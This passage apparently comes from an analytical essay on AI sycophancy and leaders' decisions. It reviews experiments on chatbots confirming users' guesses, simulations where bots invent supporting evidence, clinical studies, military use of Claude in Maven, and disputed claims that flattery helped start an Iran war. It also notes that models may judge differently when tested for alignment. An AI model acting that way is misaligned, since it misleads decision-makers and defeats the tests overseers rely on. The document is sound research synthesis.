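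If d₀ is the evidence a person starts with, d₁ is the chatbot's example and h is any hypothesis, Batista and Griffiths show that

average of p(h | d₀, d₁) = p(h | d₀)

The average covers people who start from the same evidence and pick hypotheses in proportion to how well that evidence supports each one. If 30 out of 100 such people begin with the right hypothesis, about 30 will still hold it after talking to the chatbot. But each person tends to become surer of the hypothesis they began with.

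The experiment used a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1960. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and had to work out the rule behind them. In this version, the rule was that all three numbers must be even. Most people who try such puzzles guess something narrower, such as even numbers that rise by two. Over three rounds, 557 people recruited online told a chatbot built on GPT-5.1 what they thought the rule was, rated their confidence from 0 to 100, and received another sequence.

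The researchers instructed some versions of the chatbot to choose sequences that fitted the person's guess, and others to choose sequences that contradicted it. A third kind showed random even numbers, and a fourth had no instructions about which sequences to choose.

| Sequences shown | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| Chosen to contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
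| Chosen to confirm the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Chatbot's own choice | 5.9% | +5.4 |

Without special instructions, the chatbot did no better than the version told to confirm. Each sequence it was supposed to show was a true example of the rule, so people could be misled without reading anything false. The minister could be similarly misled if she asked for precedents in which the neighbouring state backed down. Three genuine cases might impress her, but she would also need to know how often it stood firm.

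The five-point rise in confidence is small. Random sequences lowered people's confidence by 57 points, because a sequence such as 14-2-8 shows at once that the numbers don't have to rise by two. Most of the harm therefore came from people not seeing such evidence. This comparison was exploratory, and the people who saw random sequences were the most likely to leave before giving a final rating (16%, against 2% of those who saw confirming ones).

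A fifth version of the chatbot had instructions to praise people's thinking enthusiastically, but none about sequences. Of the people who used it, 11.8% found the rule, twice the share for the chatbot without instructions. With about 100 people in each group, the gap may be due to chance, but it is no evidence that praise made people less likely to find the rule. The answers from the chatbot without instructions may not reflect a tendency to please people. Batista and Griffiths note that it might have treated a stated guess as a request for examples that verify it.

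The puzzle took about five minutes and nothing depended on the answer. Political opinions are a little closer to a minister's concerns. Rathje and colleagues (2025), cited by Batista and Griffiths, found that short conversations with a sycophantic model made people's attitudes more extreme and certain. They also came to rate themselves as more intelligent and empathetic.

### Whether perfect reasoning would help

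In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) tested whether a careful thinker would notice the pattern of agreement in a longer conversation. They simulated users who apply Bayes' rule without error. The researchers, most of them at MIT, wanted to explain why some people become convinced of outlandish ideas after long exchanges with chatbots.

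The simulated user wants to know which of two claims is true and starts out thinking them equally likely. In each of 100 rounds she voices one of the claims, with a probability equal to her confidence in it. The bot then privately sees two pieces of evidence, each with a 60% chance of pointing to the truth. When impartial, it reports one of them at random, but when sycophantic, it reports whatever best supports the claim she just voiced, and may invent it. The researchers varied the share of rounds in which the bot was sycophantic and counted how often the user became at least 99% sure of the false claim. Any harm arises without the bot aiming to convince her of either claim.

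When the user believed the bot was impartial and it was, she almost never became 99% sure of the false claim. Her risk was measurably higher when the bot flattered her in only 10% of rounds. When it flattered her in every round, she became convinced of the false claim half the time. In that case, the bot's reports contained no information about the world, and her first stated opinion determined her final belief.

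A ban on invented evidence reduced the problem but did not remove it. The reason is easiest to see with a bot that always flatters but must report something true. When the user voices the false claim, at least one of the two pieces of evidence supports it 64% of the time, and the bot reports that one. When she voices the true claim, the bot has nothing but contrary evidence only 16% of the time. If q is her confidence in the false claim, the chance that the next report favours it is

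0.64q + 0.16(1 − q) = 0.16 + 0.48q

When she is 50% confident in the false claim, the chance that the next report is misleading is 40%, the same as with an impartial bot. But once she is more than about 71% confident, the next report is more likely to strengthen her false belief than to weaken it. Receiving three more misleading reports than accurate ones is enough to push her confidence above that level.

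Chandra and colleagues then simulated a user who knows that the bot may be sycophantic. She first considers every degree of sycophancy equally likely, then revises that estimate along with her opinion of the claim. She went wrong far less often. When the bot flattered her in 10 to 50% of rounds, she was still more likely to go wrong than a user with an impartial bot. Her risk fell when the bot flattered her more often, because she could then recognise the flattery. If the bot could report only true evidence, flattery was harder to detect, and her risk kept rising as it became more frequent.

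These results are more alarming for the trusting user than for the wary one. A theorem about likelihood ratios limits the wary user's risk. If she starts at even odds and her beliefs about the bot are right on average, her chance of ever becoming 99% sure of the false claim is at most about 1%, averaged over the degrees of sycophancy she thought possible. Chandra and colleagues stress that even a very small increase matters among a billion users, but it would matter much less across 200 major decisions a year.

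The bigger worry is that real people may not behave like the wary user. The paper cites experiments in which some people who noticed a chatbot's flattery became sceptical, while others accepted it or even liked it. It also describes two men whose delusions grew worse even after they came to suspect that their chatbots were flattering them. On the other hand, the simulated user learns about the world only through the bot, whereas a minister has other sources. If she looks at a satellite photograph of a neighbouring country's tanks, it could counter much of the effect of a chatbot's agreement.

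### When doctors asked for a second opinion

Most participants in these experiments were members of the public considering a personal quarrel or an abstract puzzle. An experiment on executives' forecasts is closer to the decisions leaders make, but medicine is also a useful comparison because doctors have to make decisions with incomplete evidence and researchers can check whether they were right.

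*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in which 70 American physicians were given case histories based on real patients and a version of GPT-4 designed to work with them. One group could use the model from the start. The other group wrote their own answers first, then pasted them in with the case for a second opinion. The model had instructions to analyse the case independently before considering anything the physician had written.

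The model's analysis appears not to have been independent of the physician's. The researchers checked 29 cases from each group to see whether the model's list of diagnoses included all three that a physician had proposed. It did in 3% of cases when the model hadn't seen the physician's answers and in 48% when it had. For recommended next steps, the figures were 24% and 52%. This comparison was small and unplanned, and a sensible colleague might also have added a physician's ideas after hearing them. But physicians who saw their diagnoses repeated in a supposedly independent analysis had less reason to feel reassured than they probably thought.

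The physicians still did better with the model's help. They scored 75% on average with conventional resources, 82% after a second opinion from the model, and 85% when they used it from the start. The second opinion improved the score for the final diagnosis and next steps in 36% of cases and lowered it in 8%. The model could repeat all of a physician's diagnoses and still provide useful information, because it listed five and so had room for two new ones.

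Physicians who used the model from the start did about 9% better on the final diagnosis and next steps than those who asked it for a second opinion. If the model echoed physicians' own answers in its second opinions, that would help explain the gap. Everett and colleagues suggest another explanation, that the model is more persuasive when people read its answer before forming their own.

### When the machine confirmed a mistake

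The minister's problem arises when the model agrees with a mistake she has made. In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024) studied a similar problem with 28 pathology experts, who estimated the share of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. At least two weeks later, the experts repeated the task with predictions from image-analysis software. When a prediction resembled an expert's earlier mistake, the expert followed it more closely and felt more confident.

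Part of the first result may be trivial, since an expert who ignored the software and repeated her old estimate would also end up close to any prediction that resembled that estimate. The increase in confidence is harder to explain this way. Time pressure made the experts rely more on the software overall, but weakened the link between agreement and acceptance. This is weak evidence against the argument that a crisis would make a leader especially vulnerable to confirmation.

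Rosbach and colleagues also describe a study by Rosenbacke in which medical professionals assessed the risk of recurring ear infections. When the AI confirmed a wrong diagnosis, almost none of the physicians changed it, and these cases accounted for two-thirds of all errors in the study.

A newer experiment with a language model produced a similar pattern. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology physicians answered 16 questions each. They then saw an answer from CORA, a system that cites passages from medical texts, and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Their first answer was wrong in 215 of 736 decisions. CORA was right in 171 of those cases, and the physicians corrected themselves in 110 of these. In the other 44, CORA was also wrong, and no physician reached the right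 answer, whether CORA made the same mistake or a different one.

None of this proves that agreement made the mistakes persist, since a physician with no AI system might also have stuck to her first answer. As in the number puzzle, the clearest loss is the correction a better adviser would have given.

### Whether expertise protects people

Expertise partly protects against bad advice that contradicts an expert's own view. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, summarised in *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

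Dermatologists in another experiment were much more stubborn. According to *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), they kept 85.6% of their correct answers when the AI system's advice was wrong, but adopted only 10% of its correct answers when their own were wrong. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* (2025), a study of doctors examining the oesophagus, experts likewise remained more confident than non-experts whether or not the AI system was accurate.

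A general distrust of machines doesn't help much in telling good advice from bad. The review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (2026) found that experienced clinicians trusted AI systems less than junior clinicians did, but that clinicians often couldn't distinguish correct recommendations from incorrect ones. When CORA gave wrong advice, the physicians who used it kept a correct answer in 23 of 25 cases if they thought none of its citations supported the advice, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought at least one did. The numbers are small, and the researchers didn't control which citations seemed convincing, but evidence that looks relevant may overcome an expert's caution.

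Someone can resist contradiction from an AI without resisting its agreement, and confidence in their own judgement may make them welcome agreement more. Bashkirova and Krpan (2024), in *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*, found that psychologists trusted an AI system's advice on triaging patients more, and accepted it more often, when it matched their own judgement. Rosbach and colleagues report that the psychologists who rated their own expertise highly were more sceptical of advice that differed from their judgement. Many of the clinicians interviewed for *Exploring the Views of Dermatologists, General Practitioners, and Melanographers* (2025) used AI as a "validator" for decisions they had made themselves.

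Someone who listens this selectively can become overconfident even with an honest adviser. If the minister is right 60% of the time and consults an independent model that is right 80% of the time, the model will agree with her 56% of the time. If she raises her confidence to 86% whenever it agrees and ignores it whenever it objects, her confidence will average 74%, which is 14 points too high. If the model always agrees, her confidence will always be 86%, or 26 points too high. In this example, slightly more than half of the excess comes from her own confirmation bias, and training away the model's sycophancy would not remove that part.

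AI support may also reassure specialists more than it reassures people outside their field. Radiologists in *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (2023) were 0.32 points more confident on a seven-point scale when advice was labeled as coming from an AI system instead of a human. For physicians in other specialties, the difference was only 0.06 points. Both differences are small, and they reflect advice in general, not only advice that agreed with the physicians.

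One trial outside the laboratory found no effect on doctors' decisions. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (2026) compared the clinical notes of physicians who had a chatbot's help with the notes of those who didn't. The two sets of notes were not reliably distinguishable and showed no significant differences in diagnosis, tests or treatment plans. This is good evidence that the doctors weren't simply copying the chatbot, but much weaker evidence about the effect of agreement, because a chatbot that confirmed what a doctor already thought would leave the diagnosis in her notes unchanged.

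The experts in these studies were also working within their own specialty, where they had years of practice on similar cases. A defence minister may have spent her career in party politics and never faced this neighbour in a crisis. She could be as confident in her own judgement as a specialist, without the experience that helped some of the radiologists recognise bad advice.

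## Military commanders and the dispute over the Iran war

Military commanders usually have long experience of war, which a defence minister may lack, and some of them already ask language models for advice. Maj. Gen. William "Hank" Taylor, who had recently become acting commander of the US Eighth Army in South Korea, told DefenseScoop that "Chat and I are really close lately". Small Wars Journal's *AI is Not a Replacement for Your Staff. Or Your Therapist* notes that he talked about predicting supply shortages, using the chatbot for personal decisions and encouraging his subordinates to do the same. Nothing he said shows that the chatbot flattered him or changed any of his decisions.

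Other senior officers talk mainly about speed. Adm. Brad Cooper heads Central Command, the US military headquarters for the Middle East. In March 2026 he praised "advanced AI tools" for helping leaders "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react" (quoted in O'Connor, 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, a Newsweek analysis).

Some military requests reveal more than others about what the officer wants to hear. A request to sort a thousand intercepted messages by location reveals very little, but a request for plans can contain an assumption. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of the US European Command entering data on Russian troop movements and asking for ways to deter Russia, which assumes that there is something to deter. If the troops are on a routine exercise, a model that simply lists options does what the officer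 asked but leaves his mistake uncorrected.

### Where the language model sits in Maven

The Maven Smart System is the US military's main software for finding and striking targets. The data company Palantir built it, and it grew out of a 2017 programme to bring AI into military work. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024. The system shows this information on one map, where an officer can select a target, compare the aircraft that could reach it, order the strike and watch the result.

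Most of this doesn't require a language model. Computer-vision models mark possible targets in images, and a recommendation algorithm ranks the forces that could carry out a strike. The language model is in a layer called the Artificial Intelligence Platform, where officers can ask questions in ordinary English, search documents and set up assistants for particular jobs. Anthropic's Claude was the model in that layer when the Iran war began. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the US agency that analyses satellite imagery, has said language models can help analysts interpret an adversary's intentions and develop courses of action.

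Accounts of Claude's role differ slightly. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* describes it as an add-on that makes the rest of the system easier to use, and cites Shashank Joshi of The Economist as saying that it doesn't directly recommend targets. But the Wall Street Journal reported that Central Command used Claude for "intelligence assessments, target identification and simulating battle scenarios" (quoted in Olson, 2026, *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?*). Both could be true, since a model that summarises other software's findings can help identify a target without choosing it.

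The table shows which outputs could shift toward a commander's view. Its last column is inferred from how each part works, not measured.

| Output | What produces it | Room to bend |
|---|---|---|
| Label on a vehicle in drone video | Computer-vision model | Little, because it receives images and no opinions |
| Ranking of aircraft for a strike | Recommendation algorithm | Little, unless officers change the criteria |
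| Summary of reports about a site | Language model | Some, through what it includes and stresses |
| Courses of action | Language model | Much, because the request often reveals the favourite |
| Reading of the enemy's intentions | Language model | Much, because there is rarely a known answer |

The enemy's intentions are the greatest worry. The success of the defence minister's border plan depended on a guess about what the enemy intended, and a wrong guess can make every later step pointless even if each strike hits its target.

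Joshi describes a targeting process in which a commander requests options for a particular scenario. Intelligence staff then build a list of possible targets and a list of places forces must not strike. Specialists match weapons to targets, a lawyer advises on the consequences, planners turn the list into a war plan, and operations staff issue orders to units. The commander's preference enters the process with the initial request, before anyone else has started work. The lawyer may prevent an unlawful strike, but isn't responsible for judging whether the campaign will bring down a government.

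Maven also reduces the number of people needed for targeting. An assessment quoted by CSIS found that a US Army corps using the system in exercises matched the most efficient targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq War with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000. Most of those 2,000 would have been in no position to dispute the strategy, but a smaller team has fewer people who might notice a bad assumption.

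The best-known error of the Iran war probably came from outdated data rather than sycophancy. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, a US missile hit a girls' school in the city of Minab. Reported death tolls range from 156 to 175. According to Defense One, a preliminary Pentagon investigation found that the building had once belonged to a neighbouring military base, and that a fence had separated the two since some time between 2013 and 2016. The Defense Intelligence Agency had apparently missed the change. An outdated database would have listed the same target whether the commander was eager or reluctant to strike.

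### The claim that flattery helped start the war

About three weeks into the war, Mohammed Omar made a much larger accusation in *Was the Iran War Caused by AI Psychosis?*, published on House of Saud, a website about Saudi affairs that seems to have no connection with the royal family. ("AI psychosis" usually refers to delusions that people develop in long conversations with chatbots.) The article begins with three claims about AI systems: that targeting software produced over 1,000 strike coordinates in the first 24 hours, that simulations projected a rapid collapse of the Iranian regime, and that logistics models forecast that US forces would secure the Strait of Hormuz in 12 hours.

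Omar's explanation is that RLHF had trained the models to reflect their users' biases. Vadrot, a newsletter writer who retells the article at length and agrees with it, adds that the models reinforced the planners' false premises and turned fragile guesses into technical-looking statements that were hard to challenge.

Some of the article's material has independent support. CSIS and O'Connor also report more than 1,000 targets on the first day. As Dawn's *Costly reliance* (2026) describes, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a memo in January 2026 calling for an "AI first" military and putting fast adoption ahead of perfect alignment. Omar treats Hegseth's removal of AI guardrails as part of the problem, but the restrictions that Anthropic and the Pentagon disputed concerned mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Removing them would not make a model more likely to tell a planner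 that his war would be short.

The argument depends on the forecasts about the regime and the strait, and the evidence for them is poor. Dawn's columnist attributes similar predictions to "news reports" without naming any, and Vadrot relies on Omar. Neither identifies a simulation, the office that ran it, or an official who saw the result. The Soufan Center's *AI Integration in Operation Epic Fury and Cascading Effects* (2026) stated on 3 March that details of how the military had used Claude for planning and simulations were not public. The Wall Street Journal's phrase about "simulating battle scenarios" supports the claim that simulations took place, but not any claim about what they predicted.

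The claim nevertheless spread widely. AI Productivity's *When AI Agrees Too Readily* repeated an analysis that gave sycophancy a central role in drawing the United States into the confrontation. The Ukrainian site IT News, in *Війна з Іраном могла початися через "психоз" ШІ*, was more careful and called it a provocative hypothesis. It cited the MIT simulations of perfectly rational users as support, but noted that they concerned ordinary chat, not military planning. Such simulations show that flattery could mislead a careful planner, but not what output anyone at the Pentagon received from a model. The number of outlets repeating the claim adds little evidence, since they may all draw on the same article.

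VPK.name's Russian article *Что пошло не так с разработанным ИИ планом войны в Иране* (roughly, "What went wrong with the AI-designed plan for war in Iran") relays a different explanation, that the planners' AI had learned from years of Western media coverage, which showed Iranians as oppressed, backward and ready to revolt. This explanation has no better evidence behind it, but if the optimistic forecasts existed, flattery would be only one possible reason for them.

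Omar also recalls Millennium Challenge 2002, a Pentagon war game against an enemy that resembled Iran. According to Vadrot, retired general Paul Van Riper commanded the enemy side, sent orders by motorcycle and sank 16 US ships in the opening hours. The Pentagon stopped the exercise and ran it again with a scripted US victory. Vadrot sees this as a precedent for the AI simulations. It also supports the sceptics, because these planners protected their assumptions without using a language model.

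### What is known about the decision

*War games and warnings on Strait of Hormuz went unheeded by Trump* (2026), a New York Times report republished by The Philadelphia Inquirer, attributes the misjudgement over the strait to people and doesn't mention AI. US officials had played war games about a conflict with Iran for years, and participants told the reporters that in the games Iran responded to a major attack by closing the strait. Dennis Ross, who worked in the Obama White House, said, "Every single time, the first thing we focused on was the strait". John Bolton, a national security adviser in Trump's first term, said the strait had been central to their discussions too.

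The White House hasn't released the details of its planning, so the report offers likely explanations. Trump may have expected Iran's government to fall before it could act. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, had assured him the government could be toppled, and a US raid had captured Venezuela's president only weeks before. Some officials thought Iran wouldn't close the strait because doing so would cut off its own oil exports. The Pentagon had planned mainly for mines, which would have blocked Iranian tankers too, but Iran relied on missiles and drones and let its own oil through. A White House spokesperson replied that the whole administration had been prepared for anything Iran might do.

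Trump said that before the attack he had expected Iran to strike first, "based on what Steve and Jared and Pete and others were telling me". He meant his envoy Steve Witkoff, his son-in-law Jared Kushner and Hegseth, and he also mentioned Secretary of State Marco Rubio. The remark appears in Lawyers, Guns & Money's *The calls to attack Iran were coming from inside the House of Saud* (2026), a blog post unrelated to Omar's article despite its title. New Lines Magazine's *Target Trump* suggests that Trump's belief that Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, was intent on killing him may also have influenced him. People familiar with the planning told reporters that forecasts from government agencies were a secondary consideration, though earlier administrations had treated them as integral to such decisions.

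The absence of AI from these accounts is only weak evidence that it played no part. An aide who had prepared a briefing with a chatbot might not mention it, and a journalist might not ask. Central Command's use of Claude is also inconclusive, because a headquarters can use a model to plan an attack without the president hearing anything the model predicted about the attack's political results.

In June 2025, about eight months before the war, Rubio publicly said that closing the strait would be "economic suicide" for Iran. If a model agreed with him in February 2026, it was repeating an opinion he already held and may have had little effect on him. The same was true of some leaders before the Iraq war. A model's agreement could have mattered more to an official who had not yet made up his mind, or who had attended the war games and was wondering whether to object.

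### What critics blame instead

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, wrote *In the Iran war, it looks like AI helped with operations* after hearing a diplomat remark that AI seemed to have helped with operations but not with strategy. In what he called a hot take, he suggested three reasons. Strategy needs a deep understanding of the world, which he thinks these models lack. It also requires them to reason about situations unlike those in their data. The third reason was sycophancy, and he found it easy to imagine some senior Pentagon leaders succumbing to it. This is speculation, and he reports no case in which it happened.

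A reader commented on Marcus's post that, just before the war, they had asked DeepSeek, a Chinese model, for the odds that the Trump administration would succeed in replacing Iran's regime with one it found tolerable. The reader recalled the answer as "basically zero" but provided no transcript. Another commenter suggested that planners had asked a different kind of question, closer to a request for ten things to bomb.

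After the war had begun, Alex de Waal, a conflict specialist at Tufts University, ran a better documented test for the World Peace Foundation's *Should President Trump Have Consulted Claude on Iran?* He asked Claude to write a memo from the national security adviser to the president on what might result from joining an Israeli attack, using only public material from 26 February 2026 or earlier. He gave no sign that the president favoured the war. Claude put the chance of a rapid political collapse at 10 to 15%, a prolonged regional war at 40 to 50%, and a stalemate with hardliners in control at 35 to 45%. It also predicted that Iran would close the strait without waiting for the military situation to become clear.

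De Waal checked that the memo's sources were old enough, which reduces the danger of hindsight. But he reports only one memo, and his prompt asked for risks and ways Iran might retaliate, so even a sycophantic model would have listed plenty of both. The Pentagon's model may also have had different instructions and access to secret files.

Both tests count against the idea that language models would naturally have predicted an easy victory, but not against sycophancy. Claude would be sycophantic if it gave a gloomy forecast to a neutral questioner and a cheerful one to a hopeful planner. Neither test includes a cheerful forecast given to a hopeful planner.

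By 26 November, when O'Connor's analysis appeared, experts had other explanations for what had gone wrong. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told him that the targeting systems mainly existed to generate as many valuable targets as possible. The software didn't assess whether hitting them would bring victory. In Feldstein's view, leaders "conflated speed/scale with military victory". US forces hit 13,000 targets in about a month. By July, according to Axios, Cooper was telling Washington that they had mostly run out of designated targets, and there was still no clear victory.

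Calling this sycophancy would stretch the word too far, even though the system operated on its users' assumption that more strikes meant more progress. A program that lists targets for anyone who asks doesn't adjust its answer to the user's opinion, just as a calculator doesn't when someone enters the wrong sum. A language model might be sycophantic if it wrote the covering note and called 13,000 strikes a sign of success. O'Connor also reports that, according to former officials, the systems largely did what their makers had programmed them to do.

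Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian casualties "often came from false assumptions that go unchallenged". AI can speed up such errors if it copies existing military tasks. He thought checking the results afterwards mattered more than whether a human or a machine decides. An assumption might go unchallenged because of flattery, but a shortage of time would have the same effect. John Arquilla, a military scholar, offers an older explanation. *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling* (Arquilla, 2026) presents the war as another failure of strategic air power, this time assisted by AI.

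### Use, error and agreement

People in this dispute have mixed up three claims: that the military used language models in the war, that the models' output was wrong, and that it was wrong because the models agreed with their users. The evidence is much stronger for some of these claims than for others.

There is good evidence that the US military used AI in the Iran war. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that senior US officials have said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify priority targets and help choose weapons. The reports about Claude's use rest on the Wall Street Journal's sources and are consistent with what CSIS found about Maven's design. Officers' questions to Claude and its answers remain secret.

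There is some evidence of error in AI-supported work, though less about language models. In the Minab strike, the known mistake was in the data. Officials quoted in the press also blamed ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, and the Pentagon had not published its findings when O'Connor wrote. An Arabic summary of his analysis, Wattan News Agency's *هكذا خذل الذكاء الاصطناعي حرب ترمب على إيران*, includes a more alarming case. CNN reported in September that AI-generated intelligence had led the US to believe, wrongly, that a Chinese cargo ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. According to the report, the mistake was discovered only after US forces had moved to force an inspection of the ship, and one source thought the episode had nearly started a war. But nothing in the summary suggests that the AI had told anyone what they hoped to hear.

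The alleged forecasts are harder to judge because nobody has published them. The predictions of a quick collapse that Omar and Dawn describe proved badly wrong. Gizmodo's *Using Grok to Bomb Iran* states that a memorandum officially ended the war on 15 June, after 108 days, while O'Connor described Iranian strikes continuing in November under a government led by Khamenei's son.

Even so, one war is limited evidence about a forecaster. Suppose one model had given rapid collapse an 80% chance and another had given it 12.5%, the midpoint of Claude's estimate for de Waal. The first model gave a 20% chance to what happened and the second gave it 87.5%, so the outcome favours the second by a factor of

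0.875 / 0.20 = 4.4

That is a good reason to trust the second model more, but it falls well short of proof that the first was badly made.

No public evidence shows that any forecast was wrong because a model agreed with its user. A transcript in which a planner predicts a quick victory and the model concurs would not be enough, since a model with bad information would have concurred too. Staff could also have produced a misleading forecast with a perfectly candid model. If one simulated war in eight ends in rapid collapse and the staff run ten simulations, the chance that at least one shows a collapse is

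1 − 0.875^10 = 0.74

An officer who wanted good news would then have something to forward to his superior. The flattery would be his own.

To separate these explanations, investigators could put the planners' original requests to the same model again, changing only what the user seems to expect.

| Reason for an optimistic forecast | Reply to a user who expects collapse | Reply to a user who doubts it |
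|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Optimistic | Much less optimistic |
| Slanted training data or intelligence | Optimistic | Equally optimistic |
| Staff forwarded the most hopeful result | Varies from run to run | Varies in the same way |

They would need the full prompts, the standing instructions, the files the system retrieved, and every result, including those the staff discarded. They would also need the same version of the model, which may be difficult to get. The day before the attack, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, with six months to phase them out. Unless somebody kept a working copy of the version in use that February, nobody can repeat the test exactly.

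Such a replay could show that a forecast was sycophantic, but not that it helped cause the war. To establish that, investigators would need emails, briefing papers and meeting notes from before 28 February that show who read the forecast and whether anyone changed position afterwards.

### What crisis simulations have tested

Outside researchers can't see the Pentagon's records, but several teams have tested public models in simulated crises, most of them asking whether the models are aggressive. *Managing Escalation* summarises an early experiment in which models controlled eight countries and chose from 27 possible actions over a simulated 14-day crisis. Every model tested tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly, and the researchers found no predictable pattern in when the models did so.

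*AI Arms and Influence* (2026), by Kenneth Payne of King's College London, offered models 30 options, from complete surrender upward, in seven kinds of nuclear crisis. The scenarios differed in time pressure, whether the two sides had equal stakes, and whether there was a reason to strike first. Logos Press reports in *Anthropic's Claude used in US operation "Epic Fury"* that models used tactical nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games. The models were playing the leaders themselves, so they had no user whose wishes they could follow. The result is alarming if one imagines a model in command, but it does not measure sycophancy toward a human leader.

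Another study, *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026), compared models with people in a simulated crisis over Taiwan. In the opening round, models acting for the United States chose between steps such as sailing through the Taiwan Strait and holding exercises with allies. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) describes an earlier war game in which models and national security experts differed in how aggressive they were and how readily they suggested autonomous weapons. It also calls for research into how a model's suggestions affect the people who receive them, which a game between models can't show.

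*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) is the study closest to the question of sycophancy. It adds sentences to a basic scenario to see how the model's choice changes. In one example, China has struck US nuclear infrastructure, and the added sentences are "Strategists argue that this may be an existential threat to national interests" and "Some are advocating for using a high yield nuclear strike in response". The model rejected a nuclear first strike as disproportionate and chose an option that it described as nuclear deterrence without starting a nuclear war.

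These sentences report what unnamed strategists think and state no preference of the user's own, so they test whether a model defers to a source. A commander who writes "I intend to strike unless you find a serious objection" might have a stronger effect, because models in the multiple-choice experiments usually agreed more with users than with experts described in the third person. None of these crisis studies appears to have varied only the user's stated preference.

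Without such a test, an agreeable model is easy to miss. A cautious commander would soon notice a model that recommended a strike in 80% of cases whatever he wanted. But a model that recommended a strike to 80% of eager commanders and 20% of reluctant ones would look balanced on average, and each commander would think it sensible.

Researchers could easily adapt the border plan test to a military crisis in which the commander favours a strike, opposes it or expresses no view. If the model's true rate of recommending a strike were 50% when the commander expressed no view and 65% when the commander favoured one, about 170 replies to each of these two versions would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual threshold for statistical significance. Researchers would need to test many different crises before drawing a general conclusion. They should also check whether the model's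 estimates of the enemy's intentions change with the commander's view, because a model could recommend the same action to everyone while giving a commander who favours a strike a more hopeful account of how the enemy would respond.

They would also have to consider whether the model behaves normally during a test. The title of *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (September 2026) suggests that it may not. An obviously artificial crisis might therefore draw a more cautious reply than a real request full of unit names and coordinates. Armed forces could reduce this problem by testing the model with requests that officers wrote during past exercises, changing only the sentence that reveals what the commander wants.

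## Financial, corporate and government leaders

The evidence about leaders in business, finance and government consists mainly of one experiment with executives, some tests of models on financial questions, and press reports about politicians. None of it shows that a model's agreement led to a bad decision by a real leader.

### What ChatGPT did to executives' forecasts

*Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions* (Parra-Moyano et al., 2025), an article in Harvard Business Review, describes the experiment. The researchers showed about 300 managers and executives the recent share price of the chip-maker Nvidia and asked each to forecast privately what it would be in a month. Half then discussed the stock with colleagues, while the other half asked ChatGPT about it. Everyone could then revise their forecast. *AI made executives worse at stock picking* (Çelebi, 2025), a summary on the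 news site Dataconomy, adds that the researchers assigned people to the halves at random, told the ChatGPT users not to talk to their peers, and chose Nvidia because its price had risen so much.

The executives who used ChatGPT became more optimistic and more confident. Their revised price forecasts proved worse than the ones they had made before consulting it, according to the article's introduction. The discussion groups became more cautious and their forecasts improved, according to its abstract.

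This is good evidence that a chatbot can make experienced people more confident in a worse judgement, but it is weak evidence of sycophancy. A sycophantic adviser would make optimistic executives more optimistic and pessimistic ones more pessimistic. Suppose 80 of 100 executives expect the price to rise and 20 expect it to fall. The table compares an adviser that moves each forecast $5 further in the direction the executive already expected with one that is equally optimistic with everyone.

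| Adviser | Forecasts of the 80 who expect a rise | Forecasts of the 20 who expect a fall | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with each user | +$5 | −$5 | +$3 |
| Is optimistic with everyone | +$3 | +$3 | +$3 |

The average can't distinguish the two advisers, because either could produce a general rise in optimism if most people started out hopeful, as they may well have after looking at Nvidia's chart. Results for the executives who expected a fall would show the difference, since only the sycophantic adviser would make them more pessimistic.

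*What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?* (Chen, Green and colleagues, 2025) provides independent evidence for the second kind of adviser. It found that language models' forecasts extrapolate too much from recent trends, even though the returns on individual stocks tend to reverse. The forecasts were also too optimistic, and their ranges of likely outcomes were too narrow. A model with these faults would probably have encouraged anyone who asked about a stock that had been climbing. Parra-Moyano and colleagues give another explanation, that ChatGPT's authoritative voice and detailed answers reassured people. Either faulty forecasts or a reassuring style would produce overconfidence without the model agreeing with anyone.

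The finding about accuracy also depends on how one stock behaved. If Nvidia had risen faster, the ChatGPT users' optimism would have seemed justified. The experiment would be more informative about sycophancy if the researchers repeated it with several stocks, including some that had been falling, and had only some participants tell ChatGPT their forecasts.

### Whether chief executives are especially easy to mislead

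Aaron Levie, chief executive of the software company Box, wrote on X in May 2026 that "CEOs are uniquely prone to AI psychosis" (Angelo, 2026, in Fortune). He argued that chief executives are too far from "the last mile of work" that remains after a model has produced something, so they see AI when everything goes well and their employees deal with the rest.

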